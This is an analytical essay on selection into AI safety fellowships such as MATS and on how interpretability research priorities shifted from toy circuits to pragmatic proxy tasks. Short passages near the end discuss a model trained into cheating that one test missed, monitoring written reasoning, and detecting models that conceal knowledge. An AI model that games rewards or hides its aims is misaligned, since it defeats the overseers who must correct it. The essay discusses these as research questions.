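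The projects in this section are also among the successes, and experienced people led or supervised all of them. A newcomer starting a 12-week fellowship can reasonably hope for a preprint at the end, but should allow six months to a year for a peer-reviewed paper.

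## Which people the programmes selected

Experienced people led or supervised all of the fellowship projects described above, and competition for places is one likely reason. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. These figures come from a commenter, evidently writing for MATS, in the forum discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

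### How many applicants get in

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 804 got far enough to apply to particular streams. The streams shortlisted 189 people; 126 received offers (5.7% of all applicants) and 63 went on a waiting list. The 5.7% figure is within the 4–7% range that MATS gives on its website.

The count is one of 31 short analyses in *MATS fellow selection*, dated 10 May 2026. This is the most detailed public evidence on who gets into any of these programmes, but it has no named author and isn't on MATS's own website, although whoever made it had MATS's internal data. Mentions of "project memory" and of a file called CLAUDE.md suggest that a coding assistant did much of the work. Where the text contradicts the tables, as it does in several places, the tables are safer to rely on.

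Anthropic doesn't publish an acceptance rate for its Fellows programme. Its page gives the number of fellows, more than 200 since early 2025, but not the number of applicants. Virginia Tech's news item *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* reports that the second cohort had 32 fellows from 2,000 applicants, or 1.6%. A rate of "less than 1.3%" has also circulated online for 32 fellows from "over 2000" applications. That rate would require more than 2,460 applications, which is possible, but 1.6% is better supported.

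| Route | Round | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's SOAR | 2025 | over 500 | 142 | under 28% |
| SPAR | autumn 2025 | not given | not given | about 18% |
| MATS | summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| ARENA | summer 2026 | 571 | 27 | 4.7% |
| Anthropic Fellows | second cohort | about 2,000 | 32 | 1.6% |

The SPAR figure comes from an applicant's blog post, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025). The ARENA figure covers only people who started the course, so the share of applicants offered a place may have been slightly higher. Still, ARENA was about as hard to get into as a fellowship, although it teaches the basics. Problem lists and most hackathons have no comparable barrier.

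Acceptance rates make getting into at least one programme look harder than it is, because people apply to several at once. yeedrag applied to seven and was rejected by MATS, but received three offers, including one from ERA, a fellowship that yeedrag believed made offers to only about 1% of applicants.

### Degrees, experience, time and place

About a third of the participants in ARENA's last four cohorts (37 of 110) had a doctorate or were working on one. The share was similar among the 33 fellows Nanda described in 2025. It was lower at MATS as a whole in summer 2023, when MATS reported that 13% of its fellows had a PhD and another 10% were studying for one. Most entrants don't have a doctorate, but doctorates are much more common among them than in the general population.

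Applicants to MATS have also become better qualified on paper. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% three rounds later, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. The accompanying text describes the opposite trend for both groups. The summer 2026 column is unusable because its shares total only 75% and the doctoral share drops to 8% in a single round. The categories probably omit a quarter of the applicants, including many with doctorates.

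Neither Anthropic nor MATS requires previous experience in machine learning. Anthropic also says applicants don't need a PhD or published papers, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. But applicants who meet the stated requirements still have to compete for places. One applicant, yeedrag, had a first-author conference paper, an internship spent testing AI systems for weaknesses and full marks on the MATS coding test, but didn't get a place at MATS.

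MATS advises prospective applicants to improve their chances by joining a programme such as SPAR, taking a course such as ARENA and publishing their work. The entry routes have therefore partly become steps towards one another. A 2026 forum post, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be, and puts MATS and Anthropic Fellows in a "Frontier" group. Its author used Claude to fill in the grid and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based", but the placement of MATS is consistent with the programme's own advice.

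Programming requirements vary more than academic ones. Apart's first interpretability hackathon invited people who couldn't code, whereas ARENA and many MATS streams test applicants' coding ability. According to yeedrag, the average MATS applicant scores 540 out of 600 on the coding test, though some people got in with 480 or 500.

Free time matters at least as much. SPAR asks for as little as five hours a week, while MATS normally expects full-time work for 12 weeks. An earlier version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* allowed 20 hours a week, but only for "very promising applicants with concurrent responsibilities". When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, half chose independent research, 46% studying by themselves and 41% a job at a technology company. Many seem to have had the summer available for research anyway.

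Location also limits who can take part. About half of MATS fellows are international, according to MATS (2026), and some streams are remote. In early 2026, Anthropic did not sponsor visas for its fellows and required them to have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. People who can't travel can apply to online programmes, but these are usually unpaid. Of the 13 programmes that yeedrag lists, the ten in-person ones pay and the three online ones don't. Nanda's paid online phase is an exception.

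MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender in four rounds. Among applicants whose gender MATS recorded, the share of women rose from 24% to 31%. In summer 2026, 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men passed the final stage. Women did slightly better than men in two of the three earlier rounds and slightly worse in the other. All these differences are well within the margin of error, but gender is missing for more than a third of the summer 2026 applicants, so a moderate bias in either direction could go unnoticed.

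### How MATS scored applicants in summer 2026

Before summer 2026, MATS streams mostly reviewed their own applicants. That round, a language model graded everyone who passed a first screen, using rubrics that MATS had set. Applicants to empirical streams, which include interpretability, received a score from 0 to 4:

score = 0.50 × r × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS

TE = 0.50 × MLE + 0.30 × SWE + 0.20 × Math

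RS stands for research skills, TE for technical execution and SS for soft skills. Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering (MLE), software engineering (SWE) and mathematics. The multiplier r is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

Take an invented applicant, a physicist with good research experience in an adjacent field, and assume that each part also runs from 0 to 4. The physicist gets 3 for research skills, 2 for each kind of engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills:

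1. Research skills contribute 0.50 × 0.85 × 3 = 1.275.
2. Technical execution is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.4, which contributes 0.35 × 2.4 = 0.84.
3. Soft skills contribute 0.15 × 3 = 0.45.

The total is about 2.57, just above the average of 2.46 for empirical applicants who reached the final stage. If the language model had rated the same physics research as distant, the total would have been 2.19. That difference of about 0.38 is more than five times the effect of a whole point in mathematics, which changes the total by 0.07.

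Interpretability mentors had different priorities, favouring mathematics and research skills over engineering. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* uses logistic regression to estimate how each part of the score affected an applicant's odds of being shortlisted in a given field. In the eight interpretability streams, the coefficient was +1.16 for mathematics, +0.81 for research skills and no more than 0.23 for either kind of engineering. An applicant who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics, and the same in everything else, had about 3.2 times the odds (e^1.16). For research skills the factor was about 2.2.

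Streams on AI control and oversight valued software engineering (+0.49) and soft skills (+0.46) most. According to the text, they also counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but its coefficient in the table is +0.15.

These estimates are rough. The interpretability streams shortlisted only 41 of their 604 applicants, and the regression used the 325 applicants with complete scores. The analysis gives no margins of error for the coefficients and leaves out Nanda's stream. Still, 7% of the score is far below the largest coefficient. A strong mathematician with little engineering experience could easily have missed the cut before any interpretability mentor saw the application.

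### What the scores predicted

The analysis measures prediction mostly with AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. With an AUC of 0.70, the successful applicant has the higher score in 70% of such pairs.

In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the summer 2026 score has an AUC of 0.82 for predicting who made a shortlist among all 1,683 empirical applicants, but 0.68 among the 791 who reached the final stage. The first figure overstates how well the score predicts shortlisting, because MATS used the score to decide who reached that stage, and the applicants it cut had almost no chance of being shortlisted. Range restriction lowers the second figure, which covers only applicants already selected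 using the score.

Range restriction occurs when a selection process removes most of the variation in the thing being tested. Suppose a coding test predicts research performance well among everyone who applies, and a programme admits only people who score above 550 out of 600. If the programme then studies only its own fellows, it is comparing people who scored 560 with people who scored 590. That difference may have little to do with performance, so the test looks useless even though it kept out people who would have struggled.

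This complicates the results of MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which covers a commercial coding test used in the three cohorts before summer 2026. The test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Its correlations with mentors' later ratings of the fellows were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the test and the ratings put people in the same order.

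The analysis treats this as a robust reason to give the test less weight or drop it. That seems right for choosing between two good programmers, since three cohorts of 57 to 71 people show no sign that the higher scorer does better. But only people who got in were rated, so the data can't show how applicants with really poor scores would have done. Some fellows with low coding scores presumably got in because they were exceptional in another way, which would also hide any benefit of coding skill.

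Nothing else in the application predicted mentors' ratings very well either. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test scores, education and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' judgements of things like publications and motivation. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts respectively. C2's text incorrectly puts the figure below 25% for every cohort.

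The true figures are probably lower, because a regression with many features and few people fits noise. The first cohort's regression appears to have used five features on 57 people, and five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% on average. The other two appear to have used nine features on 67 and 55 people, where chance would give about 14% and 17%. So the first result is no better than chance, and the others are modest.

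The ratings are also an imperfect measure of research ability. Mentors rated people they had chosen themselves, and *MATS fellow selection* notes that their scores for four qualities mostly rose and fell together, as if mentors had formed one overall impression. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, despite changes in how MATS selected people. The changes may have made no difference, or mentors may judge each cohort against what they have come to expect.

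### Whether a work test finds people whom credentials miss

The summer 2026 round partly tests whether Nanda's research task finds good researchers who don't look good on paper, because 23 people from his online phase also went through the general MATS process. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, nine passed the general scoring stage and 14 did not. Streams later shortlisted five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%).

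The general score did not appear to predict which of Nanda's people a mentor would want. The 14 averaged 2.12, compared with 2.87 for the nine who passed. Without the second route, MATS would have rejected eight people whom at least one stream wanted.

The data don't show which streams shortlisted these people, so it may have been Nanda's own. If he ranked the people he had just watched for five weeks, the result shows only that his judgements were consistent. He had about eight places in the research phase and the streams shortlisted 13 of the 23, so other mentors may well have chosen some of them, though a shortlist can be longer than the number of places. The analysis also gives the general cut-off as 0.00, which can't be right, because the group said to have fallen below it averaged 2.12.

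Even if other mentors did choose some of the 14, their choices would reflect the online phase as well as the 12-hour task, because the online phase had given the 14 better skills and a project to show. Mentors' ratings from the summer would be more informative, especially those from mentors who didn't know how each fellow had got in. The round ended in August, so MATS should have the ratings by now.

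MATS also let 14 people through to the final stage because they had scored in the top 10% on the coding test. Streams shortlisted five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. A single strong test result can therefore identify applicants whom mentors want but the general score would have rejected, although the same type of test failed to predict ratings in earlier cohorts.

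Credentials other than degrees also matter. In MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more strongly linked to being shortlisted than any other type of reference, raising the rate by 12.4%, presumably in percentage points. MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their answers with a reference ranking. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with that ranking and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. Agreement may reflect knowledge of the field, but it also favours people who already know the field's prevailing views. An anonymous research task would be fairer to outsiders than either personal references or the risk ranking.

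### The unpaid hours

The strongest argument against work tests is that they are unpaid. At the $30 an hour that MATS has used to set stipends, the 12 to 22 hours that Nanda's task takes would be worth $360 to $660. Someone between jobs can do it in half a week, but a parent with a full-time job may need every free evening for a month, even though tests of ability are supposed to help such applicants.

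Ordinary applications also take a lot of time. yeedrag spent about 60 hours on seven applications, including 22 on MATS, 13 of them on questions from individual streams, and 17.5 on Astra, another paid fellowship. The ERA application took only 3.5 hours and led to an offer. Being able to apply more than once also helps. In summer 2026, MATS streams shortlisted 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, mainly because returning applicants were more likely to get through the early stages.

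MATS reduces the burden on applicants by leaving the most time-consuming work until last. According to MATS, its first form for summer 2026 took most people one or two hours. In the current round, only those who advance do the coding assessment, which MATS expects to take three to five hours. But the early decisions depend on what people can put in a form, and a process like that would have cut 14 of the 23 people in Nanda's online phase. A programme could avoid this by giving everyone a research task of an hour or two and then paying the best performers to do a longer one.

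### What a test measures when AI can do it

Language models have made written applications less useful as evidence. In summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. The question most people answered asked them to explain how they had ranked AI risks. Streams shortlisted 5.1% of those whose answers to it were flagged and 9.7% of those whose answers Pangram rated as human-written.

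The difference doesn't prove that using a language model hurts an applicant. Weaker applicants may rely on one more, and the detector makes mistakes, particularly with people who use a model to correct their English. The grader was also a language model, so it was often grading text written with another model. The May analysis recommended a clearer policy. For the Winter 2027 round, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* warns that MATS monitors applications for language-model use.

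More worrying is what happened to a test designed to measure research taste. Applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction in writing, and 393 of them received a score. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results by grade:

| Grade | People | Average score | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
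| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as well as the best unflagged group, which made up only 14% of those who took the test. A language model could apparently already earn top marks for judging a research idea on paper. Streams shortlisted only three of the flagged applicants, but some of the 55 at the top may also have misused AI undetected.

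A 12-hour project is harder to fake than a short essay, because the applicant has to run experiments and make sense of unexpected results. But coding agents have become much better at this kind of work since Nanda wrote his 2025 instructions. When models write applicants' code and prose, he can therefore rely less on the applicants' judgement to tell them apart.

Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour take-home test for applicants to a joint MATS stream. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the test results and the general MATS score among the 87 people who took the test. Range restriction explains some of this, because all 87 had already passed several stages. The margin of error also runs from −0.17 to +0.26, so the two scores could be weakly related in the full pool. Still, the result gives no reason to treat them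 as interchangeable, and it is a small reason not to rely on any one measure.

Some programmes now rely more on live conversation. ERA gave yeedrag a prompt, 30 seconds to think and five minutes to record an answer, followed by an hour-long interview about AI safety. Astra's research assessment ended with a 30-minute presentation. An interviewer from Google DeepMind also set a coding problem and then asked about a proposal in yeedrag's application. yeedrag had barely thought about the proposal since writing it and felt the interview had gone badly, but received an offer.

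An interview like this takes half an hour of each person's time and shows whether applicants understand what they submitted, but it favours people who speak fluent English and think well under pressure. Nanda's online phase tests understanding much more thoroughly, because participants have to explain their decisions to a partner. He can only do this for about 32 people, though, and he still has to choose them from their written work.

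## Which research problems the programmes favoured

The programmes selected problems as well as people. Newcomers need a question that fits the time they have, and their choice depends heavily on who is available to supervise them.

### How a deadline narrows the choice

Most experiments fail or raise another question, so progress depends heavily on how many a team can run before the deadline. A two-week sprint gives a pair about 80 working hours. That is enough for 160 experiments if each takes half an hour to plan, run and review, but only ten if each requires eight hours of training. This favours experiments that only need to run small models that are already trained.

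Existing tools and easily checked answers help for the same reason. The team that discovered feature absorption used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already published, and tested them on a word's first letter, which nobody disputes. Miller and Neo could tell within a weekend whether a neuron made " an" more likely. Finding out whether a model was trying to deceive its users would have taken them longer, because they would first have had to decide what counted as evidence.

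Deadlines only partly explain the preference for algorithmic problems, because readers of Nanda's 200 problems had no deadline and still favoured the algorithmic ones. Problems with a clear end point seem to attract people even when they have plenty of time.

The need to publish also affects which problems fellows choose. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. The share had fallen during the programme, and MATS thought this was because fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. Concentrating on publishable projects is sensible for someone who needs a job, but it discourages work on questions that may take a year or produce a negative result.

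### Topics from 2022 to 2025

Nanda's 2022 list is the only one with categories that are easy to count. At least 56 of its 339 entries (17%) are about toy language models or algorithmic tasks. Another 108 (32%) are about what individual neurons and features represent, including how a model stores several features in the same neurons. The later lists divide the field differently, so the results of a count would depend mostly on how the counter sorted the entries.

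The table below shows the change in subject. The latest change came on 1 December 2025, three weeks before the deadline for his summer 2026 round, when his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use whatever method works.

| Source | Typical object of study | Typical project |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's list, 2022 | A toy model or GPT-2 small | Find the heads or neurons behind a behaviour |
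| Apollo's list, 2024 | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Build a benchmark to compare them |
| Nanda's MATS suggestions, 2025 | An open reasoning model | Edit a step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| *A Pragmatic Vision*, December 2025 | A safety problem in current models | Choose a measurable task and try the simplest methods first |

The newer experiment of editing one sentence of a model's reasoning uses some of the same logic as activation patching, since both change one thing and check whether the answer changes. Editing a sentence is easier to start, because the researcher can read the sentence but has to work out what an activation means.

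### Casper's case against toy problems

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that mechanistic interpretability had become too comfortable with easy problems. He was writing soon after REMIX and the first Apart hackathons, and he thought the field should correct its course partly because large efforts were under way to bring in junior researchers. He had four main complaints:

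- Researchers chose their own examples and presented the ones that worked, without allowing for how many they had tried.
- They studied toy tasks whose solutions a person could easily guess. In Casper's view, a problem that a person can solve with a simple program doesn't need a neural network, so success on it says little about the problems that do.
- The work relied on experts inventing explanations by hand, which would not scale to large models.
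- After years of effort, the field had produced no tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

Casper did not think the individual results were wrong. He called Nanda's study of modular addition thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, and praised Wang and colleagues for their tests. He also wanted exploratory work to continue, but not to make up most of the field's research.

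Nanda described a related pressure in notes on his talk *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He wrote that speaking to an audience pushed him to make a messy field look neat and somewhat hopeful, when "possibly the entire project is doomed".

A reader who replied to Casper gave the best defence of toy problems. More people can work on them, they take fewer resources to repeat, and they let a researcher study one difficulty at a time. They also allow a fair test of immature methods, and the field can drop any method that later fails on larger models. This is a good argument for having some toy problems, but it doesn't answer Casper's complaint about their proportion. It also holds only if somebody later tests the methods on larger models, which a newcomer with a deadline rarely has time to do.

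### Two networks with a hidden rule

Casper turned his criticism into a test by inventing two rules, training a small network on each, and challenging readers to recover the rule by examining the network. Because he had invented the rules, they could not pick a convenient task, and he could check their answers. He and Nanda offered $1,500 in charity donations as prizes.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both challenges at one of Apart's hackathons and finished them afterwards. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023), they explain the first network, which sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had told readers that the rule was simple and had given them an image of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

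They started with a layer of 200 neurons. When they reduced its activity to two dimensions, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the arms. The hint image, a 1, lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative, with light and dark reversed, lay along the other. They identified 48 neurons that detect similarity to the hint image, 31 that detect similarity to its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. The network puts an image in class 1 if either group of detectors is active enough.

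They then wrote this as a formula. Let x be a pixel of the new image and c the matching pixel of the hint, both between 0 and 1. The score is Σx(c − ½), summed over all pixels, and images with a middling score belong to class 0. Casper's actual rule used a different quantity, the total difference between the two images, Σ|x − c|. He had put images with a middling difference in class 0. The two rules look unalike, but if every pixel of the hint is exactly 0 or 1, then

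Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2Σx(c − ½)

The first term on the right is the same for every new image, so an intermediate score always means an intermediate difference. Real digits have some grey pixels, so the match is close but not exact. The formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and Casper accepted the answer.

Tests also strongly supported the mechanism. For images that resembled the negative, disabling the 31 neurons reduced the network to guessing, while disabling the other 48 had almost no effect. For images that resembled the 1, the opposite happened. Under causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations, 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

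The second network was a one-layer transformer that put pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. Casper's rule combined several inequalities with a remainder on division by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network hardly used its attention heads in any interesting way. When they fixed the attention weights at their averages, it still labelled 92.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% normally. In simplified form, the network puts the pair (x, y) in class 1 if

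a₁(x) + a₂(y) > s and b₁(x) + b₂(y) > t

Here a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are lists that each store one value for every possible number, and s and t are thresholds. The four lists contain 452 values and reproduce at least 91.5% of the network's answers to 12,769 pairs. The network had memorised the pattern in compressed form and filled in the gaps. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that nobody could practically recover Casper's rule from the network, because the network had not learned it.

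In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called the first solution a clear win and the second a solution with an asterisk. He thought the second result counted against a common hope that networks contain neat programs like the one for modular addition. If many networks interpolate between examples instead, a researcher may understand a network perfectly and learn little about the subject it was trained on. In their write-up, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had already argued that failing to find Casper's rule was no loss for interpretability, because they had worked out most of what the network was doing. They were right, since the rule would not have helped them predict what the network does.

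The challenges show that existing methods can explain some networks that the researcher didn't choose. They are much weaker evidence that the methods work at scale, because Casper called both problems "completely toy". The first was also easier than he intended. One person used the hint to find the rule without looking inside the network, although Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

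Small networks can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers tried to explain networks that read handwritten digits, and reported on their site, Transformer Circuits Thread, that the neurons looked inscrutable as soon as the network had a hidden layer. Casper's artificial rule may have produced an unusually tidy network.

The results are mixed evidence of what beginners can do. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described themselves as "somewhat experienced" and needed about 24 working hours for each basic solution, plus a few more days for tests and writing. Several other people who contacted Casper had got stuck. But a hidden answer lets hackathon participants check whether they were right, which they usually can't do.

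### Segerie's case against so many newcomers

Casper wanted interpretability researchers to choose harder problems. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that fewer newcomers should choose interpretability at all. His argument has several premises:

1. Most of the proposed benefits are available more directly in other ways. Someone who wants to predict future AI systems, for instance, would do better to study current capabilities.
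2. Complete explanations are out of reach. The indirect object circuit covers one choice between two names in a small model and takes hours to understand. For a model with only two layers, Redwood revised its hypothesis about induction heads four times and still recovered only 86% of the loss.
3. There are better ways to deal with deceptive models. Segerie expected the first human-level systems to do much of their reasoning in writing, where people could monitor it.
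4. Interpretability could do harm, by helping companies build more powerful models or by giving people a false sense of control.
5. Even complete success would leave other dangers, such as misuse, that require coordination between companies and governments.

From these he concluded that too many junior researchers were working on interpretability compared with other technical subjects. He still wanted some people to work on it, and thought its best use so far might be to attract technically minded people to AI safety. As a small piece of evidence that interpretability lacked practical value, he mentioned two hackathons he had organised on misleading correlations in data. He had strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but none did.

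Richard Ngo, in the main reply, objected to judging new science by its foreseeable uses, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before anyone understood it. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research, so people still have to examine the details of each proposal. Ngo nevertheless agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described the work as a bet on new capabilities that other safety methods could build on.

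Other replies defended interpretability as training. An organiser of ARENA said that capstone projects exist to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants drifted towards interpretability because they spent so much time around people who worked on it. One commenter thought it was almost the only subject on which junior researchers could be productive. Another thought its puzzles would be good for learning technical skills even if the research were useless in itself.

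These replies answer a different question from Segerie's, since a subject can be excellent practice and still have too many people making a career of it. The ARENA organiser's account also supports Segerie's worry, because it suggests that people chose interpretability partly because of who was nearby. To justify the number of participants in interpretability by its value as training, the programmes would need to show that people later moved to other safety work and that their skills transferred.

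Some of Segerie's premises have dated. He later wrote that interpretability looked more feasible than he had thought, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model's internal representations, though he stood by his view of priorities. A 2025 commenter pointed to a case in which OpenAI's researchers had trained a model that learned to cheat. The main test for misalignment found nothing, but a sparse autoencoder feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than usual. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would catch a model that was hiding its aims. Segerie's third premise has held up better, since Nanda's team now lists reading a model's written reasoning among the first methods to try.

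*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes the fair point that an argument as broad as Segerie's has to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible futures. That is hard to show. His claim about newcomers only requires showing that some of them would do more good elsewhere.

### How MATS changed its mix

MATS reached a similar conclusion about the balance of topics after its winter 2023–24 round, in which Casper was a mentor. Interpretability featured in 52% of the fellows' final presentations and took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. MATS judged it over-represented and planned to reduce its share in favour of evaluations, AI control and ways of supervising capable models.

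MATS could most easily change which research problems it favoured by choosing different mentors. Mentors chose the fellows, and most also shaped projects, assigned them or offered a list. MATS knew it had influence. It had about 60 fellows when it estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, so a preference for one subject could change the field's balance.

MATS therefore planned an advisory board of senior people in AI safety. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to accept 80. Twelve advisers from research nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers rated the applicants, and nearly every application had at least three reviews. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7 out of 10 and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It also gave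 extra attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas.

As a result, interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of accepted mentors than of applicants. Evaluations, oversight and control gained the most. Interpretability had a somewhat larger share of fellows' places than of mentors, so counting only mentors slightly understates its share of the programme.

MATS described this as a chain of trust, in which it chose the advisers, the advisers helped choose the mentors, and the mentors chose the fellows. It published the advisers' backgrounds but not their names. One reader objected that a description such as "worked at an AI company" gives outsiders little basis for trusting anyone's judgement. The objection matters because a board can correct a bias towards interpretability only if its members neither share it nor have some other bias.

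The latest figures suggest that interpretability's share has fallen considerably. In summer 2026, eight interpretability streams accounted for 41 of the 189 people shortlisted across all MATS streams, or about 22%. Adding the eight places in Nanda's stream raises this to roughly a quarter. In SPAR's spring 2026 round, less than 14% of projects were in mechanistic interpretability. These figures count shortlisted people and projects, while the 52% counts presentations, so they aren't strictly comparable.

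The number of MATS fellows working on interpretability may have changed much less than their share. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and places for 120 in summer 2026. If the shares of presentations and shortlists roughly match the shares of fellows, about 33 fellows worked on interpretability in the first round and about 30 in the second. Interpretability's share would then have fallen mainly because MATS added people in other fields.

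### Nanda's turn to pragmatic interpretability

The remaining streams were also changing what they studied. In his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, an idea that "hasn't really panned out". Models had proved too messy, and he saw no realistic way to understand enough of one to guarantee that it was safe. He thought partial understanding could still help a great deal if people combined it with other safeguards.

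Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, its leading method. The team announced in March 2025 that they were no longer a priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). *The Story So Far*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that attempts to use maps of a model's features for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. In the transcript of his 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple and boring but effective.

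Drawing on these lessons, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose ones that suit their skills, and measure progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task can be tested on today's models and stands in for a problem researchers expect to face later. The team accepts that much of the resulting work won't be mechanistic interpretability.

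Suppose a newcomer wants to detect models that conceal what they know. A suitable project might go like this (the example is only an illustration):

1. Take a model that someone has trained to keep a secret word, so that the right answer is known.
2. Ask the model for the word in various ways, and read any reasoning it writes.
3. Try a linear probe or a steering vector.
4. Use a more complicated method, such as a sparse autoencoder, only if the simpler ones fail.
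5. Compare how often each method finds the word.

If questioning reveals the word in 70 of 100 trials and the autoencoder in 72, the autoencoder adds very little for the extra work. The team calls this approach method minimalism. The team also allows curiosity-driven projects, but recommends setting a time limit on exploration and then using a proxy task to check whether the findings are useful.

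Newcomers can start on proxy tasks with prompts and probes, without first learning to trace a circuit. But they have to judge whether the proxy resembles the real problem, which requires research taste that most beginners don't yet have. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may behave quite differently from one that conceals its aims without having been trained to. Proxy tasks also give a score, which suits them to short deadlines, so they don't remove the old preference for questions with a visible answer.

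*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this preference will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take more work than methods that treat the model as a black box, yet researchers judge both by the same score, so the projects that survive will be those that beat the baseline, whether or not they explain anything. This is a real risk, but without a baseline researchers can easily spend years on methods that don't help, which was roughly Casper's complaint.

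A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a broader case for basic research, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, even after developing them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. The examples are persuasive about science in general, though they leave out the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere. AI safety researchers who expect very capable systems soon also have less time to wait for results.

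Feature absorption is a more modest example from the field itself. The team studied the first letters of words, which have no obvious importance for safety, but the flaw it found matters to anyone who uses a feature to monitor a model. A team judged only by whether it beat a baseline on one proxy task might not have investigated the flaw.

Nanda's team argues only that more researchers who share its goals should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", which leaves room for others to do slower work on basic problems. But newcomers need supervisors for that work, and fellowship topics follow mentors' interests. If most experienced mentors take the pragmatic approach, fewer newcomers will learn to do the slower work, and fewer people will be able to teach it later.
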